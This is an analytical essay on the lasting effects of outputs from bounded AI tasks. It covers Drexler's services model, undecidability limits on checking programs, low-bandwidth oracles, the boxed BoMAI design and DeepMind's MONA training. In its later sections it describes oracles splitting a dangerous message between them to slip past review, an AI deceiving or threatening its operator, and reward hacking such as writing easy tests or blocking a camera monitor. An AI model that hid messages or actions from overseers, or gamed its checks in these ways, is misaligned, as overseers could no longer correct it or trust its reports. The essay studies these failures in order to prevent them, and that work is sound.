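# Bounded AI tasks and their lasting effects

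## Bounded tasks and the outputs they leave behind

Many AI systems work on one task at a time. Someone gives the system a job, and it runs for minutes or hours, returns a result and stops. The result may stay in use for years. For example, a coding service might have four hours to write a scheduling program for a hospital's operating rooms. Once the program passes the hospital's tests, the service shuts down and keeps no memory of the job, but the hospital runs the program every night for the next ten years.

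Suppose the program fills each day by scheduling the shortest operations first. While the hospital is quiet, nobody notices any harm. In the sixth year, more than five years after the service was turned off, a neighbouring hospital closes and the waiting list doubles. Long operations start being postponed week after week because there is always another short one to put ahead of them.

Limiting a system's task is an old idea in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. In this example, the limits cover the four hours well enough, but it is less clear how much they help with the ten years.

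### Services instead of open-ended agents

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, that very capable AI could consist of many systems with limited tasks. He uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah gave the usual short definition in his 2019 summary of the report: an AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time.

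Drexler wanted to avoid the danger that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent with almost any far-reaching goal can pursue it better if it survives, keeps the goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Drexler recalls a version of the idea from a conversation around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

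Drexler accepts the argument but stresses that it applies only to goals that concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and he thinks that would stay true however capable it became. A better translator would know more about chemistry when translating a chemistry book, and more about human motives when translating a novel. Its job would still end at the last line, and acquiring resources for later would only waste effort. Drexler also draws on Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He takes it to mean that a brilliant system may have a small goal, though people usually cite it to warn that such a system may equally well have terrible ones.

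Training tends to have the same effect, he argues. Abilities that a task does not need use computation, so training that penalizes computation tends to remove them, much as designing a car for racing makes it useless for carrying passengers. Developers can also freeze a system before release, since a finished service does not need to keep learning. Clients then get the same version that the developers tested, and improvements come from a separate development process.

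Bounded services need not be passive. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) counted self-driving cars among the services and was content to call them agents. He asked that their tasks and goals have limits.

As Shah notes in passing, a deadline doesn't remove the value of subgoals that are useful before it arrives. If the hospital's coding service could write a better program by taking over another department's servers in the first hour, doing so would still be useful despite the four-hour limit. Something outside the service has to enforce the limit on resources.

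Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that the limits would survive competition. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, he argued, and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that keeps up with a unified agent. Whatever system coordinates all the others would probably have to run for as long as its plans did, and a company might well give it a goal like maximising shareholder value. (Ngo reports that Drexler agrees about the danger of that last step.)

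Suppose, though, that the limits hold. Drexler's argument then covers the coding service for as long as it runs. The program is another matter.

### Four bounds

Drexler describes how developers limit a task's purpose, scope of action, resources and side-effects. Slightly different categories are more useful for outputs that outlive the task.

A client can bound the computation, meaning the processing, memory and time that the service may use. The hospital, for example, allowed four hours. A client can also bound the size of the output, say to ten thousand lines of code. The objective used to score the system in training can be bounded too, for example if it counts only whether the program passes its tests on the day of delivery. Finally, the client may want to bound the effects, meaning how much the result changes in the world and for how long.

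Developers can set bounds on a task's computation, output size and objective in advance and confirm by the end of the run that they held. The task's effects come later, in places the developers may never see. So the central question is whether any of these bounds also limits those effects to a useful degree.

This hope is reasonable, but each reason for it only makes a particular kind of trouble less likely. Four hours may be too short to work out anything very devious. People can read a short program more closely than a long one. And if the objective covers only the period up to delivery, training doesn't directly favour one program over another for what it will do in year six. None of this prevents the shortest-first rule, which takes one line, requires no cunning and passes the tests.

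Drexler writes that with bounded objectives, remote and long-term effects contribute no value and so will be "unintended, not actively optimized". That is better than having a system that plans for the long term against its users' wishes. Unintended effects will often be small, cancel out, or look odd enough for someone to fix, but they can also be large. The delayed operations were unintended in exactly Drexler's sense. He also suggests that the objective should penalise side-effects that people care about, so that stronger optimisation would reduce them. But this bounds the effects directly, and it works only as well as whoever sets the penalty can foresee them.

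In the comments under Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why being bounded would stop a planning service from answering a request for a plan to cure cancer with one that causes human extinction and includes steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah granted that he had put the matter wrongly before. He replied that the dangerous subgoals are still possible, but now sit "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought this made them easier to deal with, partly because a plan is easier to inspect, and partly because the client can ask for a plan that takes the request pragmatically instead of literally. He also admitted that he couldn't really say why the problem felt easier.

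I would be wrong to count that exchange as a refutation of either man.

Dai's scenario assumes, as he states, that someone has removed the human reader, so the plan goes straight to machines that carry it out. A human reader could reject the plan. Shah's reply helps only if that reader can recognise a bad plan.

An episode is one complete run of a system on one task. In training, the word also covers the period whose outcomes can affect the reward, the score that training raises. An artifact is anything a run leaves behind that someone can use afterward. A lasting effect is a change in the world that continues or begins after the episode ends, such as the hospital's trouble, which took more than five years to start. Output review means having people, machines or a mathematical proof check an artifact before anyone uses it.

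### What carries the effects

Artifacts affect the world when people run code, build designs, believe texts or delegate work to other AI systems. An error spreads further if the artifact copies itself, and the damage lasts longer if nobody can recall it. An artifact that adapts to events may keep producing the same result after circumstances change or people try to stop it.

A computer worm copies itself, but most code spreads because people copy it. A small piece of shared code can end up in thousands of products whose makers have never read it. Code adapts only in the ways its author provided for. The hospital's program will produce a new schedule when a surgeon is ill, but it will still apply the same rule ten years later. The hospital can switch the program off at any time if it still has another way to schedule operations. After ten years it may not have one, and the staff who remember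 the old way may have left.

A design has no effect until someone spends money and material to build it. Designs therefore take effect more slowly than code, which leaves time for review. A finished bridge doesn't copy itself or adapt, and its owner can close it, though that costs money. A carmaker can recall a faulty model, though some owners will never bring theirs in. Designs for things that reproduce, such as microbes, are exceptions, because one release may be enough for them to spread and recall may be impossible. Self-replication was also a worry in Drexler's earlier field, nanotechnology. Ngo points out that Drexler advocated precise manufacturing over self-replicating nanomachines, and sees a parallel with his preference for services over a single self-improving AI.

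Texts have their effects through readers. A report, a forecast or a piece of advice can't copy itself, but readers pass it on and adapt it, applying an old argument to a case its author never considered. A publisher can withdraw a document and print a correction, but the correction won't reach everyone who read the original, and it can't undo decisions people have already made. The distinction between text and code also blurs when a machine carries out a plan with no reader in between, as in Dai's example, because the plan then works much more like a program.

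An AI system produced by a bounded task is the hardest case. It can adapt to events that its makers never foresaw, because people want it to choose actions in new situations. Its files are easy to copy, and with enough access to computers it could copy them itself. Recalling the system is simple while one company runs the only copy and very hard once the files are public. If the system has an open-ended goal, it may also have a reason to resist recall, and then Bostrom's whole argument applies to it, however short the task that produced it.

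### The risks on Drexler's own list

Drexler's report addresses these risks in a section titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". He writes that services could help people build dangerous agents and strengthen people who mean harm. Even without malice, they could disrupt businesses, employment, privacy or military security. They could also supply products that please the people they damage. He adds that services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and says that this needs further study.

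Elsewhere in the report, he mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep people talking for as long as possible. He also imagines a system with internet access whose only objective is to move money into certain accounts, and which might crash a power grid to raise the value of a bet against the market. In his 2018 talk, Drexler called instability the greatest threat for the next ten or twenty years. His examples included AI-written propaganda and a hacking system that someone releases into the world's computer networks.

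The money-maker and the hacking system lack limits, so they don't count against bounded tasks. Most of the other risks can arise even when a service stays within its limits. It can finish on time and within budget and deliver what the client ordered, and harm can still follow from the order or from how people use the result. Drexler is generally most confident about engineering design, but even there he says that effective human oversight "is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because a system can give people what they think they want and still leave them worse off.

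Drexler and his critics disagree about what kind of problem this is. In his preface, Drexler describes the question of what advanced AI systems might choose to do as relatively tractable, and shifts attention to what humans might choose to do with them. Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, disliked that framing and preferred to ask how to design the combination of people and AI to minimise the total risk from all sources.

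The hospital case gives some support to Dai's version. Neither an AI system nor a person chose to delay the long operations. Drexler's main protection against such a case is testing, and he is right that a stable product with a specific purpose is much easier to test than a system that keeps changing. But the hospital tested the program under the conditions it had at the time. To catch the fault, someone would have had to think of testing it on a waiting list twice as long.

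## What a limit on computation implies about the output

It would help if the four-hour limit made up for some of what the hospital's testers failed to imagine, and a simple argument suggests that it must:

- The service carries out a limited amount of computation and then stops.
- It affects the world only through its output.
- A limited computation can produce only a limited output.
- Therefore its effects on the world have a limit.

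The hospital enforces the four-hour limit, so the computation is bounded. Treating the output as the only channel is an idealisation, since a real service might gain access to a network, but it is a reasonable one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the same assumption in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* when they discuss oracles, which are AI systems that affect the world only by answering questions. They point out that even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through its answers. The claim about size is arithmetic, because a machine that writes at most one character per step can't write more than a million characters in a million steps.

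The conclusion still doesn't follow. Here is a complete program in the language Python:

`print("while True: pass")`

A program can print sixteen characters and stop almost at once. Those characters can themselves be a program that runs an endless, empty loop. If someone runs it, it will continue until somebody stops it or the machine fails. The first program's computation budget doesn't limit this effect, because whoever runs the printed program supplies the time and electricity.

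An idle loop is only a nuisance. Suppose instead that the printed program reads its own code from disk or memory, makes two copies of itself, starts both and exits. Each copy then does the same. After thirty rounds there would be more than a billion copies, if the machines had room for them, even though each program stops within a moment of starting.

Real computers run out of memory, and one could repair the argument by adding a limit on every computer that will ever run the output. That would be a sensible precaution, but the argument would no longer depend on the four-hour limit.

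A short program produced as output can also run for a very long time before it stops. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give examples from a contest to find tiny programs that run for as long as possible and then stop. The programs are Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one with ten rules, few enough to fit in six bytes, that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2010 Pavel Kropitz found one with twelve rules that stops after more than 10^36,534 steps.

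### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

If the client can infer so little about the output from the limit on the service, they will have to examine the output itself. One basic question is whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can answer this correctly for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

Turing explained to Christopher Strachey in 1953 why no program can always determine whether a given program will stop or loop forever, and Strachey (1965) later published a short version of the proof. If a checker T existed that took the text of any program and always returned the correct verdict, "stops" or "loops", one could write a program P that runs T on P's own text, then loops forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "loops". T would be wrong about P either way, so no such T can exist.

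Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never deleting a patient's record. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether the word "delete" appears, which anyone can check by reading.

No perfect checker can exist for whether a program deletes a record. Given any program A that deletes nothing, we can build a new program that runs A and then deletes a record. The new program deletes a record exactly when A stops, so a perfect deletion checker would also solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction, with harming humans in place of deleting a record, to conclude that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it will harm people.

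These theorems rule out a single method that always finishes, is always right, and works for every program in a general-purpose language. Programmers can still prove things about a particular program. If the hospital's scheduler goes once through a finite list of patients, a programmer can show in a few lines that it stops. A client can also insist on a restricted language in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, so that every program stops. Another option is to let the checker sometimes return "unknown". The Linux operating system has a cautious checker for small programs that extend its core. It admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

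Some particular programs are hard to prove safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that searches the even numbers for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays shut forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is an open problem, is true. The program passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps. At step 1,001, the same kind of test caught a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million.

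### Never, eventually and by Friday

Pérez-Acle also separates rules by what evidence could show whether a program follows them. If the rule is "never open the safe", watching the program will sooner or later expose every violation, but it can never confirm that the program will always comply. If the rule is "every customer eventually gets an answer", no general method can confirm either compliance or violation, because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow, and answering one customer today doesn't show that the next will get an answer.

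The hospital has the same problem. Each postponed patient might still get a date next week, so no single night's schedule breaks the rule that everyone is treated eventually. If the rule instead prohibited any patient from waiting more than eighteen weeks, the hospital's records would show the first breach, but only in year six, which is late to discover the problem.

A deadline also makes checking before release possible in principle. Whether a program does something forbidden within a set time is decidable, since one can run it for that long and look. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, take about as many steps as the whole period it is checking, up to a constant factor. The proof uses Strachey's trick again, with a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict if there is still time.

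Such programs are probably rare unless someone sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them performed the forbidden operation. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results are somewhat encouraging, but random programs are a poor model of software that a capable system has written to pass a test. A longer test would not have exposed the hospital's fault either, because it depended on an input that nobody supplied.

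Alfonseca and colleagues think restricted languages don't help with superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best human minds, because such a system would have to be a general-purpose program with the state of the world as its input. That may well be true of the system, but it can still write programs in a restricted language, and the client can refuse anything else. A restricted language is enough for a program such as a hospital scheduler, which doesn't need the full power of a universal computer.

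### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and argue that developers should construct AI systems that are certain to halt, rather than take an arbitrary system and try to verify it afterwards. They assume that someone has already written a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable.

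If a system always halts on inputs of L bits, one could then run the judge on all 2^L cases. This is decidable but infeasible, since a forty-character input is 320 bits long and has around 10^96 possible values. A more practical suggestion is to filter the output. The system computes its output and runs the judge on it. If the judge rejects that output, the system instead returns a stock output that the judge is known to accept, so the judge accepts everything the system returns.

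A language model writing one reply always halts, because its operators cap the length. But an agent, a program that keeps calling the model until the job is done, may never halt. To guarantee halting, Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state, or an objective of the form U = R(s) − C(t). R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that rises with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. They acknowledge that halting only makes it decidable whether a system is aligned with what people want, and doesn't make the system aligned.

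Whether any of this protects the hospital depends on the judge. The one-line Python program above always halts, and its output is a program that never does. For the filter to work, the judge has to halt too, and then Rice's theorem applies to the judge: it can't accept exactly those programs that behave well. It can err on the side of caution, for instance by accepting only programs that contain a step counter of their own. The guarantee then reaches the artifact, at the price of turning away some good programs. (If the artifact can start further runs, the same question comes up again for each of them.)

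The hospital's scheduler would pass even this stricter test, since it halts every night. But the hospital runs it again the next evening, and keeps doing so for ten years. This is the kind of outer loop that worries Melo and colleagues, except that the loop is carried out by an institution, so no counter inside the service can limit it.

The time cost C(t) doesn't limit what a program does after the system that wrote it stops, either. It counts only how long the system itself runs, so a program that will run for years adds no more to C(t) than one that runs for a second, if both took equally long to write. If anything, a steep C(t) favours finishing early and leaving the remaining work to the program.

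### What the bounds do imply

An output limited to n bits can be one of at most 2^n artifacts, because each bit has two possible values. If everything else in the world stays the same, at most 2^n different futures can follow, even if the output is a program that somebody runs for years.

This is very useful when n is small. Ten bits allow 1,024 outputs, and a committee could read them all in advance. The ten thousand lines of code that the hospital might allow come to about 3.2 million bits, at forty characters a line and eight bits a character. Nobody could read 2^3,200,000 programs, so reviewers have to wait and examine the one the AI produces.

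The count also limits what can pass through a narrow channel. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses the standard fact that fewer than 2^n programs are shorter than n bits. Each program prints at most one text, so fewer than 2^n texts have a description that short, and the great majority of long texts have no short description. A five-bit answer can't contain a new scheduling program, but it can pick out one of thirty-two that the hospital already has.

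Hasan goes further and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the acceptable outputs above some level of complexity, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that prints the output. The theorem in the paper doesn't quite support this. It shows that a verifier can't prove both that an output is acceptable and that its complexity exceeds a large number. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that the part about complexity is enough to block the proof. Acceptability alone may be easy to prove. For example, a simple program can confirm that a schedule never puts two patients in one operating room at the same time, however irregular the schedule is. Hasan's practical advice, to attach a proof to each output, is sound either way.

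These counts do not limit how much harm a single output can do. Even a one-bit answer can cause serious harm if it is used to decide whether to close an emergency department.

The limit on computing time also means, more loosely, that a service can choose only among the possibilities it has time to find. Suppose one candidate program in a trillion passes the hospital's tests and also does something devious in year six. A service that draws a million candidates at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a program. A short search therefore gives some protection against harm that requires a rare and contrived program.

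A four-hour limit on computation gives less protection against a trained system than against one that picks programs at random. Months of training have already shaped which programs the trained system tries first, and that computation doesn't count against the four hours. Some harmful programs also aren't rare, such as one that schedules the shortest jobs first, a textbook rule that a hurried programmer might try before anything else.

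Once the service stops after the fourth hour, it can't detect that a neighbouring hospital has closed or change its plans in response. Any reaction has to come from the artifact, so the service must have provided for it in advance. A table listing every combination of twenty yes-or-no events would need more than a million entries, and a reviewer would probably ask what it was for, but a general rule can cover the same cases in one line. Stopping the service therefore protects most when the artifact can't react at all, as with a printed report, and least when the artifact chooses its own actions.

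### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke limit the size of an oracle's output but assume no limit on its intelligence. They also assume that it would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one message it could write would lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can't send such a message because it may answer only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

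The list can also define the question. If L contains the companies on a stock exchange, the oracle might name the one whose shares will do best over the coming week. Its reward would be (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's actual rank, so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. People read these answers and act on them, whereas the paper's other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer.

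Now suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. If they join five-bit messages from two oracles, the result is one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages that nobody has examined, even though people have examined all 32 possible answers for each half.

Answers that are safe individually can be unsafe together, because each was put on the list by judging what happens when someone receives only that answer. This can happen even when no oracle is trying to escape. Suppose L lists thirty-two cleaning products, each safe when used as directed. One oracle recommends bleach for the hospital's floors and another recommends ammonia. Both answers are on the list, but the two products give off a toxic gas when mixed.

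Reviewing every pair in advance would be feasible here, but each further answer multiplies the work by 32, and ten answers make about 10^15 combinations. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an earlier paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, similarly notes that restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows any attempt to manipulate people, but that each further question is another chance to pass on part of a message. A hundred such answers carry about 158 bits, enough for some thirty letters. The hospital's program is also a sequence of characters from a short list, each harmless on its own.

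Armstrong and O'Rourke mainly worry that the two oracles might cooperate. If people can't tell whether the first five bits are right until they have the other five, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message works. They propose asking only questions that split into parts that people can verify separately. They run one oracle, check its answer, give the reward and shut it down before starting the next. They also require the reward to be episodic, meaning it depends only on the current answer. Otherwise a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over several of its own answers.

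This removes the reward for cooperating, which matters most if the oracles are as capable as assumed. It doesn't prevent combinations that are dangerous by accident. For example, someone could verify that bleach cleans floors well, reward the first oracle, shut it down, and then do the same with the oracle that recommended ammonia, even though bleach and ammonia produce toxic gas when mixed.

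## Training a system to be indifferent to what happens after its task

An episodic reward removes an oracle's reason to spread a dangerous message over several answers. Some researchers hope the same idea could make even a very capable system indifferent to everything after the episode, because nothing that happens later could change its reward. People then wouldn't have to guess what the system might try to do after the episode ends. An objective is myopic, or short-sighted, if it counts only what happens within the current step or episode.

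For the hospital's coding service, the argument would run like this:

1. The reward depends only on what happens during the four hours.
2. Training with that reward produces a system that pursues nothing else.
3. Such a system doesn't aim at any effect after the four hours.
4. Effects that it doesn't aim at are acceptable.

The delayed operations are already evidence against the last premise, because nobody intended them. The next section discusses that premise. The other three would be worth having even if the last one is false. An accidental fault in a program is bad, but one the author chose for its effect in year six is worse, because the author may also have hidden it.

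### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a locked door to try to secure the first premise. It describes a hypothetical system called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which plans to get as much reward as possible in the current episode and ignores all later ones. The design is meant to rule out a version of Bostrom's worry, in which a powerful system takes control of whatever supplies its reward and of any people who might interfere.

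BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator starts the episode, which locks the door. BoMAI then prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the computer enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. All the episode's rewards are therefore final before anything BoMAI wrote can affect the outside world.

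Cohen and colleagues represent this in a causal diagram, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences. Arrows run from BoMAI's actions to the state of the room and from there to the reward. Between episodes, when the operator can come and go, arrows also run from the room to the outside world and back. An action can therefore affect rewards through the outside world only in later episodes, which BoMAI's planning leaves out. A system has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable could raise its reward. BoMAI has a control incentive over the room, including the operator's opinion, but not over the outside world.

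"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" points out that a reassuring diagram doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because BoMAI has to learn from experience where its rewards come from. It might learn that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is the number stored in a certain memory cell. Both theories fit every observation as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI settles on the second theory, it could expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting something outside that eventually alters the cell.

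The remedy is to favour theories that need little memory. Each candidate theory is a program that may use only ℓ cells of working memory to model events during an episode, but any amount between episodes. Its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, a theory that needs three extra cells starts with a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. A theory in which the outside world does not change during the episode can leave all its calculations about that world until afterwards. A theory in which the outside world reacts and changes the reward during the episode must track the world and the room together, which should take more cells.

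A theory is "benign" in the paper's sense if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. By the Eventual Benignity theorem, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some point on, BoMAI plans only with benign theories. The proof first shows that the theory BoMAI plans with eventually becomes accurate and, if β is small enough, very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate theory needs. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign uses more memory than that, so only benign theories remain.

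The argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the paper, offers some preliminary evidence from ten simulated control tasks. The successful neural networks tended to be wider when the task had a larger state. A pendulum with a state of three numbers needed a layer of 8 units, while two walking robots with 24 numbers each needed 400 and 1,600. This is weak support because the networks control a simulated body, whereas the assumption concerns models that predict the world, and because the two walkers needed layers that differed fourfold in width even though their states were the same size.

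The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes harmless. The paper argues informally that BoMAI would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. That seems likely, but nobody could build BoMAI to test this, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

### Answers that leave the room

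BoMAI still has an incentive to control the operator's opinion. Cohen and colleagues concede that it has an incentive to give convincing solutions, and that the reward favours correct ones only as far as the operator can recognise them. They nevertheless call deception of the operator "not a dangerous failure mode", because people can keep adjusting the set-up until it works. If the operators discover that a convincing answer was wrong, a better-informed team can ask for a new proposal, then use the next episode to ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Each round should make the team harder to fool.

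This procedure works well when finding a mistake does little harm. If BoMAI offers a false proof, the operator can show it to other mathematicians, and the worst result is wasted time. But people mostly want answers in order to use them. If the operator carries a scheduling program out of the room and the hospital installs it, people may not discover the mistake until year six, after patients have waited. If the answer is a design for a microbe and someone releases the microbe, there may be no chance to try again.

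Cohen and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless he gives it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only by making the operator "its agent", knowingly or unknowingly, and that he can defeat any threat by doing nothing after he leaves. But BoMAI is useful only if the operator acts on its answers, and an operator who installs a convincing program is its agent in their sense.

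Because of the locked door, BoMAI has no reason to prefer a wrong answer that causes damage outside over one that doesn't. That makes deliberate sabotage unlikely and supports a weaker version of the paper's claim: deception is not very dangerous as long as people can find the error before much depends on the answer.

The 2021 paper describes two variants meant to reward correct answers over merely convincing ones. In one, two systems in the room argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, called enlightening, the operator ends the episode by reading a description of a hypothetical event and entering a probability for it, and nobody rates the answer. BoMAI aims to make those probabilities accurate, so it does well by improving the operator's understanding. Someone at the hospital would still have to think of the right question,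 such as how likely it is that some patients will wait more than eighteen weeks if the waiting list doubles. An operator who understood the shortest-first rule would give a high probability.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

BoMAI satisfies the second premise by construction, because it chooses its actions to directly maximise the episode's reward. Developers of real systems instead adjust a neural network until its behaviour earns a high reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied myopic objectives to this kind of training in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

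They wanted to prevent a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by behaviour that the designers did not want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up a payoff that a later action collects. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the usual method of training by reward, encourages this whenever it works. For the first action in an episode, it looks for the choice with the highest expected value of

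r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

up to the last step. Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A fully myopic objective sets γ to 0, which leaves only r₁. At the second step it counts only r₂.

A system trained this way might never learn to prepare for anything, since preparation often earns nothing at the time. MONA therefore adds a second reward. For the first action it maximises

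rᴵ₁ + rᴬ₁

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not by discovering through trial and error which early moves pay off.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper states the difference as one of control incentives. When an ordinary system chooses an action, it has a control incentive over every state and reward from that step to the end of the episode. A system trained with MONA has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a rule from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Under this rule, a causal diagram allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action, through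 that variable, to something included in the objective. Under ordinary training, such chains run through each later state to each later reward. Under MONA, the later rewards still exist, but the objective for the current action excludes them, so no such chain passes through them.

The system can still gain approval by making an action look more useful than it is, as BoMAI can gain by persuading its operator.

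### Writing tests and blocking a camera

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for its future program. A second copy of the model scored those tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

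One of the problems asks whether a triangle is isosceles, meaning that at least two sides are equal. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, every test is correct, and a program that always answers "True" passes them all. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 at the first step, and that the program then earns 1.0 on easy tests but 0.6 on thorough ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training sees totals of 1.9 and 1.5 and pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA compares 0.9 with 0.9 and pushes neither way. (These scores are invented to show the mechanism.)

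Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods and ran each with ten random seeds. The only difference was whether the second step's reward could influence what the model learned about the first. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and earned more measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that it never saw. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both groups of models tried the easy-test strategy at times, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that instructing the model to program badly makes the experiment somewhat artificial.

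The Camera Dropbox experiment used a much simpler world, a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The system earns 1 point for pushing a block into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The episode should end after one block, and it does if the camera sees the block go in. But the system can push one block in front of the camera, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push the first one in too, which takes longer but earns nearly twice as much.

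With a horizon of one step, the system put a single block in the hole, as intended. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. When the approval was less accurate, the system needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, but even with large errors there was still a horizon that gave good performance without the hack. This is encouraging, but the researchers had calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved properly, which a real overseer facing an unfamiliar task would not have.

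A third experiment, on loan applications, also produced multi-step reward hacking under ordinary training and none under MONA.

### What the overseer may look at

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the approval by checking what an action leads to, but reward hacking came back. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task after the first step, then used the final score as approval. The system no longer gained by cooperating with its own later self, but it could gain by cooperating with the frozen copy. In the test-writing task, for instance, easy tests would get high approval because the copy could easily pass them.

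The paper ranks several ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In one of the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task personally. In a looser method, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the system, without seeing what the system does next. The overseer could also ask a prediction market, but traders might notice a hidden trick, correctly expect it to score well, and raise the approval without mentioning it. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

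Researchers don't yet know how quickly the protection fades along this range. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up that reproduces the grid experiment and studies approval learned from data, treats this question as central.

MONA excludes later results from training, which sacrifices useful evidence when outputs stay in use for years. The hospital would learn most about a scheduling program by watching it for a decade. But if developers used those results as approval for the decisions that produced the program, training would again reward whatever made the hospital's records look good over the decade, including methods nobody had thought to prohibit.

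Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the test-writing task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. They advise developers to make each step as large as the overseer can still judge accurately, but safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm. They think the permissible step may be very short for strongly superhuman systems.

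The coding service delivers up to ten thousand lines at once. If an overseer rates the delivery as a whole, the program counts as one step, and Theorem 3.1 does not restrict what it contains. Dividing the work into a hundred pieces would help if the overseer could judge each piece, including how it fits with the others. The theorem's scope limits MONA's use here more than any of the experiments do, because the theorem covers a system's influence on its own later steps, and the hospital's trouble came from work the service had already finished and handed over.

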